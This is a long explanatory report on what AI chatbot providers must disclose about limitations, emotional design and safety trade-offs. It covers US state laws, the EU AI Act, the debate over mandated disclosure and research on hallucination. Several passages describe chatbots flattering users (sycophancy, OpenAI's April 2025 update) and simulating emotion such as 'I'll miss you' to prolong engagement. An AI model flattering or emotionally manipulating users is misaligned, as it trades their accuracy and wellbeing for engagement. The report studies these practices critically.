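# What AI providers must tell users about model limitations, emotional design and safety trade-offs

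## What can an AI provider be required to disclose, and to whom?

A disclosure duty in AI law requires the company behind an AI system to give information about it to users, a government agency or another company. The information may be a one-line notice that no human is answering, or a long file of test results. Most of the recent rules concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A company that runs a chatbot can learn a great deal about where it fails and how people come to rely on it, but very little of this reaches users.

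*AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), says that OpenAI uses a model to guess from usage whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It adds that, according to OpenAI, automated systems scan for prompts involving severe distress or self-harm. If the model guessed wrong about a 20-year-old student who talks to ChatGPT every evening about her coursework and family, she would get the restricted version meant for minors. OpenAI can measure how often that happens and how often the scan misses someone, but the student sees only the replies. JCOTS, which studies technology policy for the state legislature, lists the lack of information on how well such safeguards work among the drawbacks of leaving them voluntary.

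OpenAI also has data on how people's use of ChatGPT grows. *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*, an article in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that the company announced some of it in July 2026. Six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for roughly twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI published these averages voluntarily, as good news. They don't show which features drive the rise, or whether lonely users account for more of it than busy ones.

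### How many people this concerns

OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 report in the Chinese outlet DoNews that relies on Bloomberg. In February, the company's weekly figure was 900 million.

Most chatbot use is practical. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily; 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, while 10% use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research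 Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Other surveys report much higher rates of AI companionship, mostly because they ask about something broader. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adult internet users have social interactions with AI models, but it counted anyone who had used one for social, emotional or personal purposes. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026, 404 Media) reports that in a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

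Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, chatbots affect their social lives, or something else explains both. Most of these users still had a close friend in person. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used AI as a friend, nearly four in five of those users would still have one.

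Most people who use chatbots for emotional support do not use specialised products. JCOTS cites a British government survey in which around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of those, only 5% had used one marketed for companionship. American teenagers show the same pattern: 64% use chatbots, most commonly ChatGPT by a wide margin, while 9% use Character.AI, the best-known product built around invented characters. A disclosure rule for "companion apps" in the everyday sense would therefore miss most of the conversations it was meant to cover.

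### Who owes the duty

Here, a provider is the company that develops an AI system or offers it to the public under its own name. American state laws tend to use the term "operator" instead. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies it to anyone who offers Californians a platform for talking to companion chatbots.

ChatGPT's developer is also its operator. But when a start-up rents a model from a large developer and sells it as a virtual friend, the start-up is the operator. It knows what personality it wrote and which rewards it added to bring people back, while the developer knows how it trained the model and how the model did in tests. A law that covers only the operator may therefore require it to answer questions about the model that the developer could answer better. JCOTS recommends that Virginia name both developers and deployers (the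 companies that put a model into use) for roughly this reason, since both shape what the chatbot does.

California's act defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how it is marketed, it can cover a general assistant, although the act exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some smart speakers.

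New York's law applies to systems that retain information from past sessions to personalise the exchange, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's wording as slightly broader because it mentions neither retained history nor unprompted questions. How much broader is unclear, since it is hard to see how a chatbot could sustain a relationship across conversations without drawing on earlier ones.

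### Four kinds of content

The least a provider can disclose is that the user is talking to an AI, not a person. This identity notice contains no information about the particular product, so every chatbot could use the same sentence. The notice is easy to write and quick for a regulator to check, which may be why the requirement is so widespread. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found this requirement in all twelve laws they compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

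A limitation disclosure is a statement of what a system does unreliably or what people should not use it for. JCOTS cites a study of how chatbots respond to adolescent mental health emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A parent would want to know how a given product performs, and its provider could run a similar test before release. SB 243 requires a far less specific disclosure. Operators must tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", and the warning is the same however well the product handles crises. Providers usually put more detailed statements in a system card, a document published with a model to report tests, known limitations and safeguards.

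A design disclosure would cover the features that encourage attachment or longer use, together with what the provider knows of their effects. JCOTS lists a number of such features:

- login streaks and points
- follow-up questions that keep a conversation going
- expressions of simulated emotion when a user tries to leave
- long-term memory that feeds a detailed profile of the user
- sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests

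Users can see some design features for themselves, such as a login streak, but they cannot see the effects across millions of accounts. The provider's own experiments may be the best evidence of those effects. Outside evidence is thin, and JCOTS found little to support a general claim that design features cause emotional harm. In an honest design disclosure, a provider might often have to say that people stay longer with a feature switched on, but that nobody yet knows whether it harms them.

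A safety trade-off is a decision to give up some usefulness, engagement, revenue or speed for more safety, or the reverse. To disclose one, a company has to describe its reasoning as well as its product. For example, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025. That rule is public, but a full disclosure would also include how many users the company expected to lose, what harms it had on record and which milder measures it had considered.

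Many trade-offs are less visible than that one. JCOTS notes research in which models trained to be more sycophantic made more errors, while a warm and affirming tone can raise users' trust. A provider that tunes a model to please users is deciding how much accuracy to give up for warmth, but it may not record that decision, which would make it difficult for a legislature to require an account of it.

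### Four audiences, and the moment

Users have the most at stake and the least time to read, so a forty-page document probably won't help them, but a short statement can if it appears when it is relevant to what they are doing. The public, which in practice means researchers, journalists and parents' groups, can do more with numbers because it can compare products and track changes from year to year.

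A business that builds on a model can use technical detail that would not help its end users. A tutoring company, for example, has to know how the model fails before offering it to pupils. Regulators and auditors can receive and check information that a company would not want to publish, such as trade secrets or reports about identifiable people. JCOTS suggests, for example, that operators file a risk assessment with Virginia's behavioral health department, documenting the harms a system may cause and the measures taken against them.

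JCOTS calls the underlying problem "information asymmetry", meaning the gap in information between technology companies and both government and independent researchers. This definition leaves out users such as the student with her nightly conversations. Closing the gap for a regulator may not help her directly, but she benefits if the regulator acts on what it learns.

Anyone drafting a disclosure duty has to decide what providers must disclose, to whom and when. Existing laws combine these choices in quite different ways, as does a Virginia bill that went to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study in 2026 without passing.

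| Rule | Content | Audience | Moment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | The chatbot is not human | Every user | At the start of each interaction and at least every three hours | MultiState |
| Utah consumer law | The consumer is dealing with AI | A consumer in a transaction | When the consumer asks | MultiState |
| California SB 243 | Details of the protocol for suicide and self-harm | The public, on the operator's website | No date or interval set | California Legislature |
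| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols for suicidal users | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from July 2027 | California Legislature |
| Virginia bill SB 796 | Deaths, suicide attempts and other grave incidents linked to the chatbot | The state's attorney general | Within 15 days | JCOTS |

New York and Utah require nearly the same notice that a chatbot is not human. New York requires it whether or not the user has wondered, while Utah requires it only when a consumer asks, so it doesn't reach people who never suspect. California requires an identity notice for adults only where a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, so the student, who knows that ChatGPT is software, might never see one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must give the notice and, at least every three hours, a reminder to take a break.

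California's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the annual reports on its website, so information filed with a regulator also reaches the public. The act covers only crises, identity and the general warning about minors. It does not require providers to disclose an error rate, a list of features that encourage attachment or an account of any trade-off. It also does not entitle a business that builds on another company's model to information from the developer.

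### Disclosure, safe design and bans

Disclosure is one of several requirements a legislature can impose, and it is easy to confuse with the others because the same statute often contains them all. Suppose a chatbot answers "I'll miss you" whenever a user says goodnight, and people then stay for another twenty minutes. A disclosure duty would require the provider to report this behavior and its effect, but the provider could keep the farewell and users would decide what to do about it. A duty to design safely would require the provider to change the product. JCOTS, for example, proposes that Virginia require a "friction-free exit", so that leaving a chat is no harder than staying. A ban would remove the feature, or the whole product, for some or all users.

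Connecticut's new law comes close to that last option for children. Tobey and his co-authors explain that most states that add protections for minors require "reasonable measures" against certain outputs, whereas Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. The two Virginia bills mixed the approaches, and both would have required a notice every 30 minutes. SB 796 would also have imposed a design duty on operators to detect when a user was developing emotional dependence and take steps to lower the risk. Emotional dependence here means reliance on the chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces human support. HB 635 would have barred minors from companion chatbots capable of certain behaviors, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexually explicit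 exchanges.

A legal duty to design a product a certain way also tends to produce disclosures. Colorado's law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors. As Tobey and colleagues describe the rules that the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, the office would judge compliance partly by how well a provider had tested, monitored and corrected its product and documented the work. To defend itself, a provider would have good reason to record what it knows about users' emotional attachment and how it responded. The attorney general could read that record, but the teenagers using the chatbot and their parents would not necessarily see it.

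## Why require disclosure instead of banning features or leaving it to the market?

The case for disclosure starts with unequal information, because providers can measure patterns across all their users that no user could work out from their own conversations. OpenAI, for example, has searched its records for signs that people are becoming attached to ChatGPT. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company found that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment. If that share held for today's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would be about 1.8 million people.

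Without a law, competition could still lead providers with low rates to publish them, but a company that publishes an unflattering figure on its own looks worse than competitors that publish nothing. Even OpenAI's 0.15% is hard to interpret without figures from other companies measured the same way. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper on children's companion robots, criticises reliance on voluntary disclosure and points out that Character.AI added hourly warnings only after a teenager's suicide.

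A legal duty to disclose would apply to every provider. Its most familiar purpose is to help users make informed choices. A student who talks to ChatGPT every evening can't negotiate with OpenAI over how the chatbot behaves. But if OpenAI had found that people talk for longer when the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and told her so, she could take that into account when deciding whether to leave memory on.

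Honesty is another reason to require disclosure, even if research finds that people ignore what they are told. If a chatbot tells a user "I'll always be here for you" while the company plans to retire it in the spring, the company has misled her even if she would have kept talking anyway. This argument supports a duty to correct false impressions that the provider creates, but it doesn't obviously extend to disclosing an error rate that nobody has misrepresented.

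Disclosure can also change what companies do, even when few users read it. *Disclosure*, a research review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on those who must provide it. One reason is that companies overestimate how strongly the public will react, which the review calls the telltale heart effect. The legal scholar Eric Orts argues in *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a duty to report can prompt a company to examine itself, and that publication can shame it into changing. For chatbots, the pressure would probably come from researchers and journalists.

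Disclosure can also make companies behave worse. Sah and Loewenstein describe earlier research in which advisers with an unavoidable conflict of interest felt entitled to give more biased advice once they had disclosed it. In their own three experiments, where advisers could avoid the conflict, disclosure deterred them from accepting it. A login streak is avoidable in this sense because the provider can remove it. The conflict is much harder to remove when a business depends on people spending time with a chatbot, and disclosing it might do more to ease the consciences of the company's staff than to protect users.

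Finally, disclosures leave a record for later lawsuits. Orts makes this point about financial reports, which help investors and governments act when a company lies or hides material facts. If a chatbot provider had to file what it knew about user attachment, a family could use the filing in a failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that a maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about. But a company that foresees such claims may prefer not to measure attachment at all, so a duty to disclose probably needs to come with a duty to investigate.

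### Why mandated disclosure usually fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) makes the best-known case against relying on disclosure rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, both legal scholars, found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They then reviewed research on whether such rules work and concluded that they generally don't. They argue that too many things have to go right. Legislators must choose the right information, and companies must assemble and present it properly. Users must then read it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may not want to make.

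Better drafting solves only part of this, because every notice competes with all the others for attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes a mortgage form that a US consumer agency redesigned and tested with good results. But that form is one of at least 50 that borrowers receive when they sign for a loan. New York's three-hourly reminder that a chatbot is not human competes in the same way with cookie banners, app permissions and whatever else the user has clicked through that day.

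Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can do harm. Much of the cost of reporting is the same for small and large companies, so a duty to publish test results would burden a start-up selling a virtual friend more than it would burden OpenAI. Well-educated people benefit most from the information. And legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may consider the problem solved and never pass a stronger one. Another essay in The Regulatory Review accepts that disclosure fails but blames the failure to regulate markets, and calls disclosure a "fig leaf" for that failure.

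Their criticism is narrower than the title suggests, though. They object to laws that make a company give standard information to the person making the decision, and they accept that very simple information can work. When Los Angeles County put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, customers seem to have responded and restaurants became cleaner. A single grade would be harder to design for a chatbot, because the same chatbot might be excellent at helping with coursework but poor at helping someone in a crisis.

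Defenders of disclosure argue that users needn't read it, because researchers, journalists and consumer groups can read the long document and pass on the part that matters. Ben-Shahar answers that such intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it. That is plausible for a toaster, which a consumer magazine can buy and test. Researchers can test a chatbot's replies too, but they can't see how many of its users became attached over a year, or what happened when the company switched a feature on for half of them. The provider holds those records, so researchers need the disclosure. The case for disclosure still assumes that the provider reports honestly, and that users or the company will take notice of what the experts publish.

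In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb accepts much of their criticism but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He points out that some disclosures aim to influence people rather than instruct them. California's reminder to minors to take a break looks like one of these, since it can work without teaching a teenager anything. Bubb wants regulators to test which disclosures work, as researchers have begun to do with chatbot notices.

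### When a warning protects the company

A warning can also shift responsibility onto the user. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give an example from contract law, where courts can strike out oppressive terms as "unconscionable". The customer must usually show some unfairness in how the contract was made, such as a hidden term. If the company disclosed the term as the rules prescribe, it was not hidden, and the customer may lose a protection she would have had without the disclosure.

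According to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, the original proposal for a US cigarette warning mentioned cancer, heart disease and death. Under pressure from the tobacco industry, the first label said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry also won a ban on state and local warning laws.

Cigarette warnings later helped tobacco companies in court. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a New Jersey jury had found a smoker, Rose Cipollone, mostly responsible for her own death and the tobacco companies 20% responsible, and had awarded her heirs $400,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because it read the 1965 warning law as broadly protecting the companies from liability. According to the legal database Tobacco Control Laws, the Supreme Court rejected that reading but held that a 1969 act blocked claims that companies had failed to warn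 adequately after that year. Some other claims survived. The outcome depended on the wording of the statutes, so a legislature that requires chatbot warnings could avoid the same result by stating that compliance leaves other claims intact.

A company can make the same kind of argument without any statute. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer objected that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The referrals may show that the safeguards were working, but they may equally show that the system repeatedly detected danger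 and the conversations still went on.

### Can a provider disclaim the expectations it creates?

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, LMU Munich philosopher Lange (2026) argues that some obligations remain even after a disclaimer. Lange starts from the fact that a provider can rewrite a companion whenever it likes, while the user cannot hold the provider to account within the conversation. In February 2023, for example, the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its companion app Replika, and returning users felt that their companion had become a different person.

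Lange doesn't think this power is wrong in itself, since a novelist has it over a character. His objection is to combining it with a design that leads people to expect what they would expect from a friend. The argument has four steps:

1. If you intentionally lead people to form expectations, knowing that they will rely on them, you take on obligations regarding those expectations.
2. Companion providers do this through features such as a warm persona and persistent memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones.
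3. Providers therefore have obligations to users, whatever the contract says.
4. Since the provider can change or withdraw the companion at any time, the product can't support the commitment it invites. Designing it that way is wrong unless weightier reasons justify it.

Lange compares the provider to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust, until she confides her fears and family circumstances. A contract clause saying that "no fiduciary relationship is intended" would not cancel the adviser's duty to her (a fiduciary must act in another person's interests). If the adviser's firm scripted the whole approach, the firm shares that duty. Lange argues that terms of service fail for the same reason. They inform the user as a customer, while the product keeps giving her reasons to expect commitment. In his view, knowing that she is talking to an AI doesn't help, because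 the design keeps that knowledge from governing how she engages with it.

The comparison is convincing when the disclosure is in small print, but less so when it is stated plainly in the conversation. The adviser's client has good reason to believe that a person has taken on her interests. Suppose a Replika companion told its user, whenever she talked about their future, that the company might change its personality at any time, and suppose she understood this. She might well stay attached, but it is less clear that she would be entitled to expect the companion to stay the same. Lange's answer depends on the psychological claim that feeling cared for outweighs what people know about the product, which may be true of some users and not others.

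The argument also assumes intent. A provider that writes an affectionate persona to keep subscribers has that intent, but an engineer might add memory to a general assistant only so that students needn't explain their coursework twice. Lange accepts that the obligation is weaker in the second case, but he thinks the provider still has one if it foresees companion-like use and lets it continue. Evidence of what a provider intended or foresaw is mostly in its internal records, so a design disclosure could help to establish that the provider has an obligation, even if disclosing the design doesn't fulfil it.

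### A duty to announce changes

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) develops the adviser comparison into a broader theory. Developers control things that are very important to their users, who come to rely on the company but can't check what it is doing. Lange concedes that power over someone's interests is not enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have it too. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that the assistant's design supplies this undertaking, because an assistant that constantly shows concern for a user's interests invites them to rely on the company that maintains it.

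One resulting duty is candour, which means the developer must tell users about any change that matters to what they have invested in the system, explain why, and do so early enough for them to decide whether to stay. Lange counts model updates, new personas, and changes to memory or to the point at which the system intervenes among these changes. He cites research which found that the share of posts about mental health in a Replika user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update. This is good evidence that the change hurt people, but not that notice would have prevented the harm, since they would still have lost the same companion a few weeks later.

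Lange himself doesn't think notice is enough. Users warned at sign-up that a model tends to flatter may forget the warning or assume that the present reply is an exception, so the developer has to deal with the flattery as well. Where a company's interest in engagement shapes the model and nobody can separate the two, he concludes that "the conflicted activity must cease".

The argument is weakest on the undertaking. A critic could say that a friendly manner is a style, not a promise. There is also an older dispute about what fiduciary duties are. Lange notes that the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel treat them as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on had they bargained. If Easterbrook and Fischel are right, a sufficiently clear disclaimer might remove the duties after all, a question Lange leaves open.

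He also acknowledges Khan and Pozen's objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, including that enforcement is difficult at scale and that the label may displace stronger measures. He responds by limiting his theory to extended use. But he counts a general assistant that someone has customised and used for months, so the theory could still cover many ChatGPT users.

A more practical difficulty is that providers can only disclose what they know. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The quick reversal suggests that the company had not wanted this effect. If so, advance notice would have omitted the change that users most needed to know about.

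### Bans and adult choice

Bans have the advantage of protecting people who never read a notice, as well as those who read it and carry on. A lonely user may know that a chatbot says "I'll miss you" to keep her talking, and stay anyway. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a legal cap on memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because such memory speeds up attachment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says that companions should not express fear or suffering that triggers people's protective instincts, unless a clear benefit outweighs the harm.

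Requiring an off switch is a middle course between banning a feature and leaving it to the market. The European Commission largely chose this course for addictive features in the Digital Fairness Act it proposed in November 2026. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes that the Commission considered having companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She objects that users must now defend themselves against techniques that companies have tested on them, and she expects a repeat of cookie banners.

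The case for letting adults choose is that features that carry risks also help people. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, think that telling users they are talking to an AI is too weak a safeguard for companions. Yet they would use blanket bans only as a last resort, because bans also remove benefits such as relief from loneliness. A cap on memory might protect someone who is becoming dependent, but it could also force a student to explain her family again every evening. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found that people can experience age checks and related controls as an intrusion into an intimate space.

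Lange's fiduciary theory also gives this side some support. He argues that a company oversteps its authority if it makes its assistant less agreeable because it thinks this is better for people, even if it announces the change and is right about the benefit. His reason is that users did not sign up for the company's view of how they should live. He exempts changes required by law, so the objection restrains companies more than legislatures.

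Freedom of choice is a weaker argument when the users are children, for whom New York bans certain features, or adults who are already dependent. It also depends on disclosure, because adults can't weigh a feature's risks when only the provider has measured them. Legislators who want to ban features need the same evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the research on psychological effects as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies, and reports findings of both harm and therapeutic benefit. A legislature that banned memory or simulated affection for adults today would largely be guessing which users it was helping.

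## What must providers say about what their models do unreliably?

Researchers know far more about what chatbots get wrong than about how they affect people emotionally, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question ten times and check the answers. Providers can run thousands of such tests before a release, so a limitation disclosure should be easier to write than an account of emotional effects. It is still hard to write because a general assistant answers questions on many subjects, and it may be excellent on tax law but poor on pet illness.

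### The failures that matter most to users

Confident false statements, known as hallucinations, are probably the most serious failure, because the reply gives no sign of the error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

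Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model reads a huge collection of text and learns which strings of words are plausible. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if someone's birthday appeared in the text only once or not at all, the model has learned what a birthday looks like but has little basis for choosing one date over another.

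Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a valid statement. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any pretrained model can do the judging, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

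error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ reflects how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. So a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will produce many false ones. As a rule of thumb from a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

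This suggests that a model is likely to make things up about obscure people, minor court cases and local history, and a warning that named these topics would be more useful than a general one. But the bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Later training can get it to answer "I don't know", and a chatbot that searches the web can look the birthday up, so the provider still has to measure how often the finished product makes things up.

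Inconsistency is harder for a user to guard against. Suppose the student who talks to ChatGPT every evening asks it to check her references, and it checks three lists correctly. She'll reasonably stop checking its work, and the fourth list may contain a book that doesn't exist.

Outdated knowledge is simpler to disclose. A model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, so unless the chatbot searches the web, it may describe last year's student loan rules as current. The provider knows that date and can easily publish it, but the date helps a student only if she can also see whether the chatbot searched the web for that answer.

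Models also learn from much more English than Amharic, and they tend to do worse in languages with little written material online. Someone who uses a chatbot only in Amharic can't tell that the same question would have got a better answer in English. Models similarly do worse on some subjects than others, and the poor results of companion chatbots in mental health emergencies show how serious that can be.

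### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Summarising a model's reliability by the share of test questions it answers correctly rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 30 and scores 70%. The second guesses on all 30, gets five right and scores 75%, but it has also given users 25 false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models work like this, so developers end up training models to guess when they are uncertain. They propose changing how the main tests are scored. Even without that change, providers could improve their limitation disclosures by reporting wrong answers and refusals to answer as separate figures.

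Accuracy on a single try also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Another model scored only 19% on consistency, although it almost always answered correctly at least once when it had several tries.

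Even a low error rate adds up over a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of its answers wrong and the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that 20 answers in a row are right is 0.97 to the 20th power, or about 0.54. A student who asks 20 questions in an evening therefore has about a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, even though the provider could truthfully advertise the chatbot as 97% accurate.

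Real errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of task, though, so they aren't independent. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than with text. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of text questions and 21% of picture questions wrong, and one question in ten is about a picture. Its average error rate is still 3%, but that average doesn't describe the risk for someone who asks only one kind of question. Over 20 questions, the chance of at least one error is now 18% for text and 99% for pictures.

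Models with the same average score can also fail at different things. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that no model led on every ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Other weaknesses are common to all the models. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models failed about 62% of the counting items on all three runs. A user who checks one chatbot's count by asking another may therefore get two wrong answers.

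None of these tests measures the error rate in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers thought the failure would look absurd. Models might make fewer errors on everyday questions, which weren't chosen for being troublesome, or more, since understanding a rental contract is harder than counting mugs. Finding out would require checking a sample of real conversations, sorted by subject and language, and only the provider has those conversations.

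### What EU law requires, and who receives it

The European Union's AI Act requires detailed information about limitations, but most of it goes to businesses and authorities. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include AI for marking exams or screening job applicants and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must supply instructions that give the system's expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower it or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

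That is close to what a good limitation disclosure would contain. But it goes to the deployer, which in the act means whoever uses the system professionally. Suppose the student's university were in Berlin and bought an essay-marking system that the provider knew was less reliable for students writing in a second language. The university should find this in the instructions, but Article 13 doesn't entitle the student to see them.

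The duty doesn't apply yet, either. The EU has postponed it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as exam marking and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

A general assistant that helps with coursework will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The more relevant rule is Article 53, which covers the general-purpose models underneath such products. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. As the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out, the model's provider must:

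- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to authorities when they ask for it
- give businesses that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations"
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The minimum contents required under the second duty disclose much less about a model's limitations than the duty's wording suggests. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes the model's intended tasks, size, accepted formats and licence, but not its error rates or known weaknesses. A start-up could receive everything on the list and still not know whether the model invents medical advice.

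Authorities can get more information, mainly about the most capable models. Article 53 mentions test results for every general-purpose model, but the minimum list of information for authorities includes them only for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning their capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale. Providers of those models must describe their tests, the results and their method for identifying limitations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page.

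Most large providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has tick-boxes showing whether each item should go to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. The form has no box for users and no field for error rates or limitations. The table combines the form with the other rules.

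| Information | Rule | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups | Article 13, high-risk systems only | Organisations that use the system |
| Intended or restricted uses, and the acceptable use policy | Documentation form | Businesses that build on the model, and authorities on request |
| Reasons for the main design choices in training | Documentation form | Authorities on request |
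| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Documentation form | Authorities on request |
| Test results and the method for identifying limitations | Annex XI, models with systemic risk only | Authorities on request |
| Further detail on capabilities and limitations | Code of practice | Businesses that build on the model, if they ask and need it |
| Summary of the training content | Article 53 | The public |

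The code fills part of the gap for businesses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, a business can ask the provider for any further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. This helps a start-up that knows what to ask, but the code only encourages providers to consider publishing their documentation.

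Not every provider has made these commitments. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. But xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency rules. Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from the duties to authorities and businesses, unless they pose systemic risk. A start-up that builds a virtual friend on one of those models may receive no documentation, although it can download the model and test it.

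Sending technical detail to businesses makes sense if they then tell their own customers what matters. But OpenAI often provides ChatGPT directly to users, so it can keep what it knows about the model's limitations to itself unless an authority asks. The act guarantees ordinary chatbot users only a public summary of training content and, under a separate article, a notice that they are dealing with AI.

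Publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse it, and the act protects trade secrets. But neither seems to justify withholding how often a chatbot gets medication questions wrong, or how much worse it does in Amharic than in English.

### What providers publish voluntarily

Much of what the public knows about model limitations comes from system cards, which can include unfavorable results. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 reported that, on questions about public figures, the model answered 59% correctly, against 47% for its predecessor o1, but gave false answers 33% of the time, against 16% for o1. If OpenAI had published only the accuracy figure, o3 would have looked like a plain improvement. Few people who asked ChatGPT about a politician that spring would have seen these results.

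The provider also chooses which tests go into the card. It can drop an unflattering test from the next edition or replace it with one that makes comparison impossible. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish reports with new frontier models, but the law mainly addresses catastrophic risk rather than everyday mistakes.

Users see much less on screen. ChatGPT has long shown the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." near the text box. The line is true and quick to read, but it is the same whether the user asks about the capital of France or about mixing two medicines, so it doesn't help the user decide which answer to check.

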